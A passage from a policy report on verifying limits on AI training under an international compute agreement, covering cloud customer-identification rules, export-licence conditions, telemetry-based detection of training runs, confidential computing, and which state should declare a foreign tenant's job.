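The proposal relied on contracts to cover resellers. A US provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same standards. The provider would have to give the department a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

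State A could use the same method on its own campus. It has no direct authority over a reseller in another country, but it can forbid the provider on its territory from supplying 15,000 chips to one that doesn't identify its customers. The threat of losing the chips gives the reseller a reason to comply, although State A still depends on the provider to notice violations.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security could not estimate how many foreign resellers US providers had, because providers treat that number as a business secret. It assumed that roughly half of them had at least one and asked the public to correct that estimate. The proposed rule excluded the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so it could have required a parent company to check a customer who rented from it directly without requiring its overseas subsidiary to do the same.

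#### Reports on large training runs

The proposal came closest to a declaration of use in its rules on training by foreign customers. A provider would report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to the provider, which would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

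The report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and finish dates, and name the kind of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and disclose whether any were stolen in the previous four years. Allison and Triolo point out that cloud companies would probably have to rely on customers for some of this information, because a provider can see heavy use of its machines but knows little about a customer's methods or past security failures.

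A provider could not avoid the duty to report by deliberately ignoring the facts. The proposal defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, and the government could infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance. In one of its examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm and provides part of the investment as computing credits. If the investor has reason to believe the firm will use the credits to train a covered model, it has to report.

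The proposal left the department to set the exact size of a covered model later. Until then, Biden's order supplied a provisional test: a model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a linked cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. Nothing on the reseller's part of State A's campus would be reportable under that test, because its 15,000 chips form far too small a cluster and could not perform even half of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A country that adopted the US trigger would therefore receive no report of a run on those chips, even one far above the draft treaty's limit.

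#### The proposal in late 2026

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none was publicly known as of December 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The two halves of the proposal now differ in legal standing. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the new duties on resellers (Federal Register, 2025). The 2021 order on identifying foreign customers is still part of the government's response to the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and the President cited it when he continued that emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The department could probably complete the identity checks under that order, but it would need a new order, a law or some other authority to require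 training reports again.

### Checks as a condition of buying chips

KYC also entered US export rules through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before the revision took effect on 15 January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. Afterwards, they would consider each application on its merits if the exporter met a set of conditions. Some of these conditions concerned the people who would use the chips remotely.

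In its introduction to the rule, the department says the exporter must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out prohibited users. The binding text is weaker, requiring the exporter to obtain a description of the recipient's procedures and pass it to the department. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance, but no independent body has to test whether the recipient's customer checks work. The department does reserve the right to confirm what exporters certify.

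The exporter must also supply a list of intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The list could be valuable evidence, but it describes the customers a data center expects before the chips arrive, so it would not include later tenants. Because the list goes to the United States, which grants the export licence, the US government might know more about a data center's foreign tenants than the host country's government does.

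In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers associated with US adversaries are misusing their services. US law generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' records to the government, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), so a company that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk. His co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, says in the same press release that the bill will require companies to verify their users' identities, but the release otherwise describes no such requirement.

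Removing the legal risk is useful, but voluntary reports can't provide a complete account. When a provider files nothing, the government doesn't know whether the provider found nothing suspicious or never looked. The bill will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027.

### Duties in other countries

China has the most direct equivalent. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires providers of certain services, including cloud services and server hosting, to obtain each customer's real identity and refuse anyone who won't give it. The requirement covers domestic customers, whom the US proposal would have left unverified. However, it is meant to let the police trace fraudsters, and it does not require providers to report large training runs.

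The European Union regulates cloud companies heavily, but mostly for reasons other than identifying their customers. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, requires them to manage risks and report serious incidents. It also requires companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, which shows that European lawmakers are willing to impose identity checks on digital infrastructure. Under a separate regulation that has applied since August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one EU country can order a service provider in another to produce customer data for a criminal case, but this helps only if the provider has collected the data.

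Singapore's 2024 cybersecurity amendments provide for similar security and incident duties on major cloud and data center companies. Ordinary criminal law has partly filled the gap on customer identity. In 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Such a case depends on the supplier having asked who would receive the equipment and kept a record of the answer.

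In July 2025, Malaysia, where foreign companies have built many data centers, began requiring a permit to export, tranship or move advanced US AI chips through the country. The requirement applies to the physical movement of chips, so a foreign tenant who rents the same chips over a network does not need a permit.

### How well the checks work in finance

The best evidence on whether companies carry out KYC comes from a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. It tested firms that sell shell companies, which exist legally but do little or no real business and can hide their owners. International standards require the sellers to establish who is buying. To find out whether they did, the researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a shell company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over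 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

The researchers varied the emails at random to see what affected the firms' replies. Some supposed customers came from countries with little corruption. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption, or had a background that suggested a link to terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

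In 48% of their replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, including 22% in which they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more reluctant to deal with the customer who looked like a terrorist risk, but some still offered an anonymous company.

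The experiment is an imperfect guide to cloud computing. The researchers stopped before buying anything, and some firms might have asked for documents later. A small agency selling cheap companies by email also has less to lose than a cloud provider negotiating a contract worth millions. But the results are a strong reason not to judge State A's system by its written laws. Inspectors under a compute agreement could run a similar test by posing as customers, trying to rent chips through providers and resellers, and counting how many ask the required questions.

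A shell company can also hide a tenant's owner from a provider that does ask. If one set up a tenant's account on State A's campus, the provider could correctly verify that the company existed and still not know who was behind it. Much then depends on whether the owner is certified or verified. A customer certifies its owner by signing a statement that a named person owns it. Verifying the owner requires somebody to compare that statement with evidence from another source.

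A bank can verify the identities of a company's named owners without verifying that they own it. Under a US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018, a bank had to obtain the names of a company's beneficial owners and check their identities. It could normally take the customer's word that these people were the real owners, unless it knew of something that cast doubt on it. A criminal could therefore name a friend with a genuine passport, and the bank's file would look complete. The EU's 2024 money laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, goes further by requiring a bank to take reasonable measures to satisfy itself that it knows who the owner is and understands how the company is owned and controlled. The bank must also report discrepancies with the national ownership register.

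A public register of company owners would let cloud providers check what customers tell them about their ownership. Egan and Heim hoped that providers could benefit from a US requirement, due to start in January 2024, for companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which made up most of those expected to report. Providers can still demand an ownership chart from a customer, but they have fewer independent ways to verify it.

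Banks' record on the other steps is mixed too. Egan and Heim recount that for more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act took effect in 1972, US regulators did not enforce its reporting duties and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Problems have continued since then, and in 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States after leaving about $18 trillion of transactions outside its automated monitoring over six years.

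A developer could do the computing equivalent of structuring by dividing a project among several accounts, companies or providers, keeping each part below the threshold. Egan and Heim think providers can link accounts within their own business, since they already try to stop customers from getting around their terms. Linking accounts at different providers would require competitors to exchange information, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic methods that would let two companies find shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Splitting a project also makes training less efficient, because large training runs work best on one closely connected cluster. The loss of efficiency is smaller for a run of 10^24 operations, which needs fewer chips, than for the far larger projects Egan and Heim had in mind.

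### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Opponents can point to an estimate, cited by Egan and Heim, that financial institutions spent $274 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, including about $41 billion in the United States. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies the proposal would affect. It used 25 providers for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one. The higher count included every telecom reseller in the country, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

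Both figures are based on the assumptions that an employee needs about 20 minutes to check a new customer and that each provider opens only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year. Twenty minutes may be enough to compare a passport with a form, but not to trace an owner through three holding companies. A large provider could also open far more accounts. The figures are therefore weak evidence that universal checks would be cheap. Limiting the full procedure to customers who rent a meaningful number of chips would reduce the cost, but the $14,000 training run shows what such a limit might miss.

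The rules raise separate privacy problems for people and for companies. Customers would have to hand over personal details that thieves could steal or governments could misuse. AI developers would also reveal when they planned to train a model and how large it would be. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts objected on grounds of trade secrecy and warned President Macron that the US plan could reinforce American dominance in AI. The proposal limited who inside a provider could see the records, but that would not reassure a foreign customer whose main worry was the US government.

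Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had made its report, and would not routinely send details of foreign customers' work to Washington. This would suit a compute agreement fairly well. State A could learn from its provider that a foreign tenant had rented a large block of chips, and ask the tenant's government for the report. State A would then depend on that government being honest and being a party to the agreement.

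Some customers may go elsewhere. Companies warned the Commerce Department that foreign customers would move to providers headquartered outside the United States. When a tenant leaves, State A no longer has to answer for it, but the computing moves to a place where nobody may be checking, which is a problem for the agreement as a whole. The Seabed Disputes Chamber similarly feared that mining companies would seek out lenient sponsoring states.

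Finance offers a partial answer. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments created in 1989, sets common standards for customer checks. It also lists countries that fail to apply them, so that banks in other countries scrutinize customers from those places more closely. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for computing and note that the United States could, as a last resort, withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate. That threat is less effective against a country that already has the chips or can buy them elsewhere. An agreement requiring every party to impose the same checks would work better, provided the countries with large data centers joined.

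### What a perfect file would leave out

Suppose State A overcame these difficulties, and every provider and reseller on its territory identified its customers, traced their owners correctly and kept the files for ten years. State A could then name the developer that leased 60,000 chips, the people who controlled it, the bank account that paid the bills and the number of chip-hours it bought. It could also show that no tenant was a front for its own defence ministry, and add together the accounts of companies with the same owner.

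The file would still not show whether the developer had trained a new model or spent the quarter answering customers' questions with an old one. Egan and Heim would have the provider ask about the purpose at the start, but they acknowledge that the answer can be hard to verify. Providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. A bank is better placed because it carries out the transfer itself and can see the amount and the destination. A cloud provider that has met every KYC requirement knows which tenant ran a job, but it may have to rely on that tenant to say what the job was.

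## What a cloud provider can tell about a customer's work

If a tenant says that its 2,000 chips spent the quarter answering users' questions, the provider can check part of that claim. Chips draw power, heat up and exchange data in patterns that depend on the job, and providers measure all of this to send bills and catch faults. These measurements, known as telemetry, give a good idea of how much computing a tenant did. They often show whether the job was training, at least if the tenant wasn't trying to hide it, but not which model the tenant trained, what data went into it or what it was for.

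### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied providers' privacy policies. Customers can hardly falsify the chip-hours and types of machine on their bills, because the provider allocates the machines. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines. Some collect readings from activity counters on the chips, which show how busy the cores are and how fast data moves to and from memory. Providers don't normally collect a customer's code, data or training settings, and they usually design their services so that staff can't inspect this information.

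A cloud provider's network records show which machines were linked and so could have worked on the same job, since a large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly. Traffic in and out of the data center also helps distinguish training from running a chatbot, because a chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day, while a training run may exchange little data with the outside world for weeks.

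How much of this information a provider has depends on what it rents out. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary. It includes managed training services, in which the customer uploads data and chooses settings, and the provider's software does the training.

| Arrangement | Chip-hours and links between machines | Power and outside traffic | Chip activity counters | The job itself |
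|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site lease | Total capacity in the contract; the customer may have designed the links | Power for each hall; traffic only if the provider supplies the connection | Normally none | What the customer says |
| Bare metal | Which machines, for how long and how they connect | Power by machine or rack; volume of traffic | Few, unless the customer installs the provider's monitoring software | What the customer says |
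| Shared cloud | Which chips, for how long and how they connect | Power by machine or rack; volume of traffic | Often available | What the customer says and what the provider can infer |
| Managed training service | Full records | Full records | Full records | That it is training, which model it started from, and how long it ran |
| Hosted model | Full records | Full records | Full records | Which model is running and how many requests it answers |

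The provider knows most about a customer's work when its own software runs the job. It knows least in the top row, which includes the 60,000 chips that one developer leases on State A's campus. Yet that developer could do more with those chips than all the other customers on the site combined could do with theirs.

### Measuring the amount of computing

A cloud provider can estimate how many operations a customer performed, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simple method uses the customer's chip-hours and an assumed utilisation. With activity counters, the provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Both methods give an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the machines among several jobs.

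A ceiling is enough to clear small customers. One H100 running at its theoretical peak for 90 days performs about 7.7×10^21 operations on 16-bit numbers. The smallest number of chips that could reach the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in a quarter is therefore:

10^24 ÷ (7.7×10^21) ≈ 130

A customer with fewer than 130 H100s could not have broken the ban in that time, even at perfect efficiency. The threshold falls to about 65 if the customer used 8-bit numbers. The provider can work this out from the bill without knowing anything about the job, but it needs to know which accounts belong to the same customer, and it has to add quarters together when a project runs for longer. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers record how fast each customer's cluster is, so that a large project would still stand out if its developer divided it among several providers.

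A verifier that distrusts the provider's bills might prefer to measure electricity from outside the machines. However, electricity is a poor guide to the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

The meter measures only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and its voltage, so the same reading could mean a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power record could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the number format the operator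 declared, and hidden work in a smaller format runs faster. This bound is cautious because it assumes the worst about every unknown at once, but they also found a real schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity.

### How training differs from serving users

Telemetry is more useful for telling what kind of job a chip is running. In training, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), then software calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change (the backward pass) and updates them. Serving users needs only the forward pass. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running only the forward pass on it.

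In training, thousands of chips also compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Serving does not produce this site-wide pattern, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of requests changes at every step. An individual chip serving requests draws more power for a moment while it processes a prompt, then less while it generates the answer.

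These differences are clearest when a developer trains a large model from scratch. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with less data, has the same phases but may need only a few chips for a few hours. A common low-cost method changes only a small fraction of the model's numbers, which shortens the update. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update stood out more than any other part of training.

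Reinforcement learning is harder still for a provider to recognise. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Making the attempts uses the same kind of computation as serving users and can take up most of the time. A provider might therefore see long stretches that look like serving, with short bursts of training between them, or one group of machines that seems to serve while another trains. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers improve their best models, so a system that recognised only traditional training would miss important work.

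Scientists use the same chips for weather models and molecular simulations, many of which also compute and exchange results in regular steps. *Minos* (2026) sorted 18 programs by their power spikes and their use of the chip, and found programs from different fields that behaved alike. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur and Kulkarni, 2025) found that memory speed, not calculation speed, limited 81% of jobs on Perlmutter, a large American research supercomputer. Memory speed also limits a chatbot while it generates text, so this common measurement would not distinguish a chatbot from most of those jobs.

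Some serving resembles training. A company may use a model to process a huge file overnight, or assign a group of machines only to reading prompts. Both can produce the steady cycles that a detector would look for to identify training.

### How well software can tell them apart

Heim and colleagues cited early research from 2022 that used an MIT data set of more than 3,000 AI jobs. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, could tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and thought that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

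Rahman and Tajdari conducted the broadest of the newer studies. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU, the family of chips that includes the H100. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training.

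A 3% false alarm rate is a serious problem when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 half-minute readings from its shared cloud, and 100 of them come from training. The classifier would correctly flag about 99 of those, but also about 300 of the other 9,900, so three out of four alarms would be wrong. The provider can remove many chance errors by waiting for several readings in a row to agree, but this won't help a customer whose ordinary work always looks like training.

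Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. An operator with full control of a machine's software could falsify its internal counters, but not the readings from somebody else's probe.

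Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment at a campus with 100,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter on a facility's power supply could detect training instead. Their software follows the training rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. Using only two readings a second over five-minute observations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations without a main training run. But they tested it on simulated data, because measurements from whole facilities are commercial secrets. Their model of training draws on published measurements, while they built the model of serving themselves and have not compared it with a real site.

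#### Unfamiliar jobs

A classifier's accuracy on familiar examples is a poor guide to how it will perform on a customer's new software. When Rahman and Tajdari left one kind of GPU out of the training examples, accuracy on that GPU was still above 99% for undisguised work. When they left out one ordinary job at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%. But a classifier trained only on examples from one consumer graphics card often did worse than a coin toss on data center chips. A provider would need training examples from a wide range of hardware.

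*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used its current measurements to independently test the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One classifier, which had learned from both disguised training and honest work, labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed a disguised training run completely. A user could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which error to expect.

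That paper's check compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of its declared work, so it needs no examples of forbidden jobs. But when the recording covered only a few minutes on one day, the check wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Providers would have to record each customer's normal work over several sessions, and again whenever the customer changed its software.

Reinforcement learning is largely missing from this research. Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples include none, and Rahman and Tajdari do not list it among theirs. Real records of customers' jobs would help fill such gaps. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes one public set of records from the Shanghai AI Lab, covering 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, but AI development has changed a lot since then.

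#### Customers who hide their work

A tenant can split a project or disguise training as something else, and a classifier may do badly on disguises it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguised jobs when it hadn't been trained on those disguises. Once it had been trained on examples of them, it detected all of these jobs. Disguised jobs that used several GPUs were much easier to detect, with detection rates above 99%, because communication between the chips revealed them.

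Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the facility simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, but a small training experiment with the same technique needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A developer with plenty of spare chips might accept that. The detection rates also cover only disguises that researchers thought of, and a well-funded developer could look for better ones.

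Together, these studies support using classifiers to decide which customers to question, but not yet as the only evidence that a customer broke a rule. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which the provider would ask large customers what they planned to run, compare the answers with its telemetry, and investigate when the two disagreed or the classifier was unsure.

### What keeps the provider from looking inside

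The provider could settle many doubtful cases by reading the customer's code, but its contracts usually forbid this. Cloud companies promise not to open customer data without permission except to keep the service running or comply with the law. An AI developer would be reluctant to rent machines on any other terms, because the provider may have competing AI models.

Even telemetry can reveal secrets if it is detailed enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's design from the physical signals of chips, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided up its calculations. This is a good reason to prefer coarse readings, such as one per second, when they are enough to answer the question.

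Data-protection law is another obstacle to inspecting a customer's files, which may contain personal information about millions of people who have no contract with the provider. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A government could pass a law requiring limited inspection, but it would have to justify the intrusion.

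#### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and while it travels over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. At that point, someone who controls the machine could read it. Confidential computing prevents this by running the job in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, for which the provider doesn't have the keys. According to NVIDIA, this stops even an operator with access to the machine itself from reading its memory.

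Confidential computing has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported that only Microsoft and Google offered confidential H100s for regular use. The H100 left its own memory and its direct links to other chips unencrypted, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. With the older chips, a provider had to give a whole connected group to one customer using confidential computing. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes newer Blackwell servers that several such customers can share.

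The slowdown from confidential computing is no longer much of a deterrent to using it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode slowed well-configured model serving by about 1% to 3%, and training on eight chips by 10% to 13%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, although NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdown for serving. They did not measure jobs that run across several servers, which include all large training runs.

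Confidential mode also removes some of the provider's telemetry. NVIDIA blocks the tools that developers use to examine a program's activity in detail, because their readings could leak protected data. But the provider still knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and traffic volume. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left the chips' energy use unchanged or slightly lower. Power-based detection should therefore still be possible, although the studies of classifiers did not test it on confidential jobs.

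### Proving facts about a job without revealing it

The same hardware could help a customer show what it did. A trusted execution environment can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. A developer could use this to prove that it ran an approved program without showing anyone its data. The provider or government has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult if the manufacturer is in a rival country.

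Much of the work on proving facts about training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). It proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show an inspector how those weights came about. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train a large model on hardware outside the system.

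#### Re-running a sample

An inspector could check a developer's training record by repeating all of it, but that would cost as much as the original run. Repeating a small random sample is much cheaper:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model, known as a checkpoint.
2. It gives the inspector a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
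3. The inspector chooses some intervals between checkpoints at random.
4. A secure facility repeats the training in those intervals and compares the results with the developer's.

The developer must hand over the hashes before it learns which intervals the inspector will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare only those intervals. *OVIG* (2026) follows this order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reruns the work in trusted execution environments so that the model can stay private. It allows small differences in the results because chips don't always round numbers the same way.

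If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which one record in a thousand is false. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

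Baker and colleagues would apply the method to other jobs too. An inspector could repeat a sample of a chatbot's answers, or part of a weather simulation between two saved states. They also discuss attempts to forge a training record that would pass the test, so inspectors would need to examine the training code as well as the results.

#### Signed logs and mathematical proofs

Logs are useful only if nobody can change them afterwards. Rahman and Tajdari want chips to sign their own activity readings with a key built into the hardware, so that an operator could not replace them with readings from an innocent job. Cankaya and colleagues would put a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a data center. The device would give the inspector hashes of the traffic, and the operator would keep the originals in case the inspector asked for some of them. An undeclared job could still run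 inside, but its owner would have trouble getting the results out. They have published a design and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data that went into it, so no one would need to trust a chip or a secure facility. But these proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

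Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier, the score a finished model achieves on a test. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the questions, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. Such a proof could help show that a model meets a safety standard, but it doesn't show how much computing went into the model or what else the chips were doing.

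*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes the choice between these methods as a tradeoff between computation and trust. Trusted hardware is fast but requires trusting its maker. Replaying checkpoints takes little computation but gives only statistical confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both limitations but take a lot of computation.

| Method | What it can show | Stage in late 2026 |
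|---|---|---|
| Attestation by confidential hardware | Which software the machine loaded | On sale, though its use to prove facts about training is still experimental |
| Re-running a sample | That a declared job matches its record | Research prototypes |
| Snapshots of weights on the chip | That the model in memory belongs to the declared run | Proposed; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated one to five years |
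| Hashes of all network traffic | That nobody changed the traffic records later | A detailed design |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run | That the declared training took place | Far too expensive for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model | That the model achieves a stated score | Prototype of the main calculations |

Most of these methods check work that the developer has declared. To rule out a second, hidden job, an inspector must combine them with measurements of the whole machine. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that if the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the amount of hidden work that a power record could not rule out would fall from 1.16 times the machine's capacity to 0.059 times.

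That is a great improvement, but 5.9% of a very large cluster is still a lot of computing. If the same fraction applied to the 60,000 chips that State A's largest tenant leases, it would be about 2.7×10^25 operations in a quarter, or 27 times the draft treaty's limit. The method would work much better for a limit closer to the size of the largest training runs.

### What State A's provider could hand over

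Suppose State A passes a law requiring the provider on its campus to hand over all the telemetry it has for the last quarter, and that no customer tried to hide anything.

The provider could name the developer that leased the 60,000 chips and report how much electricity they used. If their power use rose and fell about once a second for six weeks, the provider could say that the developer had probably trained a large model. It could not say whether the developer had trained a new model or continued training an old one, or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. State A could answer some of these questions with checkpoints and logs, but it would have to get them from the developer.

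The 25,000 chips in the shared cloud would be easier to check. The provider could list every customer and clear those with too few chips to reach the 10^24 limit. It could clear all its customers without examining a single job if there were 2,500 of them with ten chips each, but if there were ten with 2,500 chips each, it would have to question them all and compare their answers with its telemetry. The draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 operations would be much harder to apply. Two H100s could reach it within the quarter at peak speed, so the provider could clear almost no customers on chip count alone.

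The provider's bill for the reseller's 15,000 chips would show one customer, the reseller. Traffic between the machines would show whether the chips had worked as one cluster or in hundreds of separate groups. If they had all worked together for weeks, State A would have good reason to suspect a large training run, but it would still have to ask the reseller who was responsible.

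## Foreign tenants and the question of which state must explain

The people who know what the reseller's 15,000 chips were doing may live under a different government from the one hosting the chips, and the company that holds the paperwork may be under the jurisdiction of a third. For example, a developer headquartered in State B might rent 2,000 H100s on State A's campus for 90 days, from a cloud provider that is incorporated in State C and bought the chips under an export licence from State D. At 40% utilisation, the job would use about 6×10^24 operations, six times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. All four governments would have some claim to know about the job, but each would hold only part of the evidence.

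### Four claims to one job

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state can make rules for everyone on its territory, and for its own citizens and companies wherever they are. But it can enforce those rules, for example by searching a building or seizing a server, only on its own territory or where another state permits it. State B can therefore order its developer to report a training run in State A, but it can't send inspectors to the campus without State A's consent.

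| State | Basis of its claim | Records it can compel | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, the host | The machines are on its territory | Chip counts, power readings, customs papers, and any logs and bills on site | The developer's training records and anything the provider keeps abroad |
| State B, the tenant's home | The developer is its company | Training records, accounts, ownership papers and the testimony of staff | Independent evidence of what the machines did |
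| State C, the provider's home | The provider is its company | Contracts, bills and customer files from every country where the provider works | The purpose of the job |
| State D, the exporter | Its licence conditions follow the chips | Sales records and whatever the licence obliges the buyer to report | Any use the buyer concealed or did not have to report |

State A has the most control, because it can cut off the power. State B is best placed to find out what the developer was trying to build. State C might notice that the same developer was renting machines in four other countries, which State A could not see.

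State D's legal claim is the most disputed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American firm to deliver its compressors anyway. The United States lifted the sanctions later that year. With AI chips, the exporter has more practical leverage, because a data center that refuses to answer the exporter's questions may not get the next generation of hardware.

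### Counted twice or not at all

Suppose an agreement tells each state to declare all computing "under its jurisdiction", a common phrase in treaties. State A lists the job because the machines are on its soil, State B because its company ran it, and State C because its provider sold the time. All three declarations are honest, but a verifier who adds them up gets 6,000 chips instead of 2,000. Overcounting is a problem even in an agreement that limits computing, because if mismatches between declarations are routine, a verifier will tend to explain them away, including one that comes from an undeclared run.

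All three states could leave the job out under the same phrase. State A could reason that a foreign company did the work, State B that the work took place abroad, and State C that its provider only supplied machines.

A developer can also exceed the draft treaty's limit without either host state's declaration showing it, even if both declarations are accurate. If it rents 200 H100s in State A and another 200 in State E, each government sees about 6×10^23 operations in 90 days, well under the limit, but the total is 1.2×10^24, which is over it. Only the developer, its home government or a provider that rented out both halves could add the two figures.

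A chip's location is the best basis for deciding which state declares it, because a chip can be in only one country at a time. The register that Scher and colleagues propose already lists locations. An agreement could then require the tenant's home state to confirm the job in a separate declaration, with the same reference number as the host state's. Each state would contribute the evidence it can compel, and the verifier would know to count the job once.

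### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

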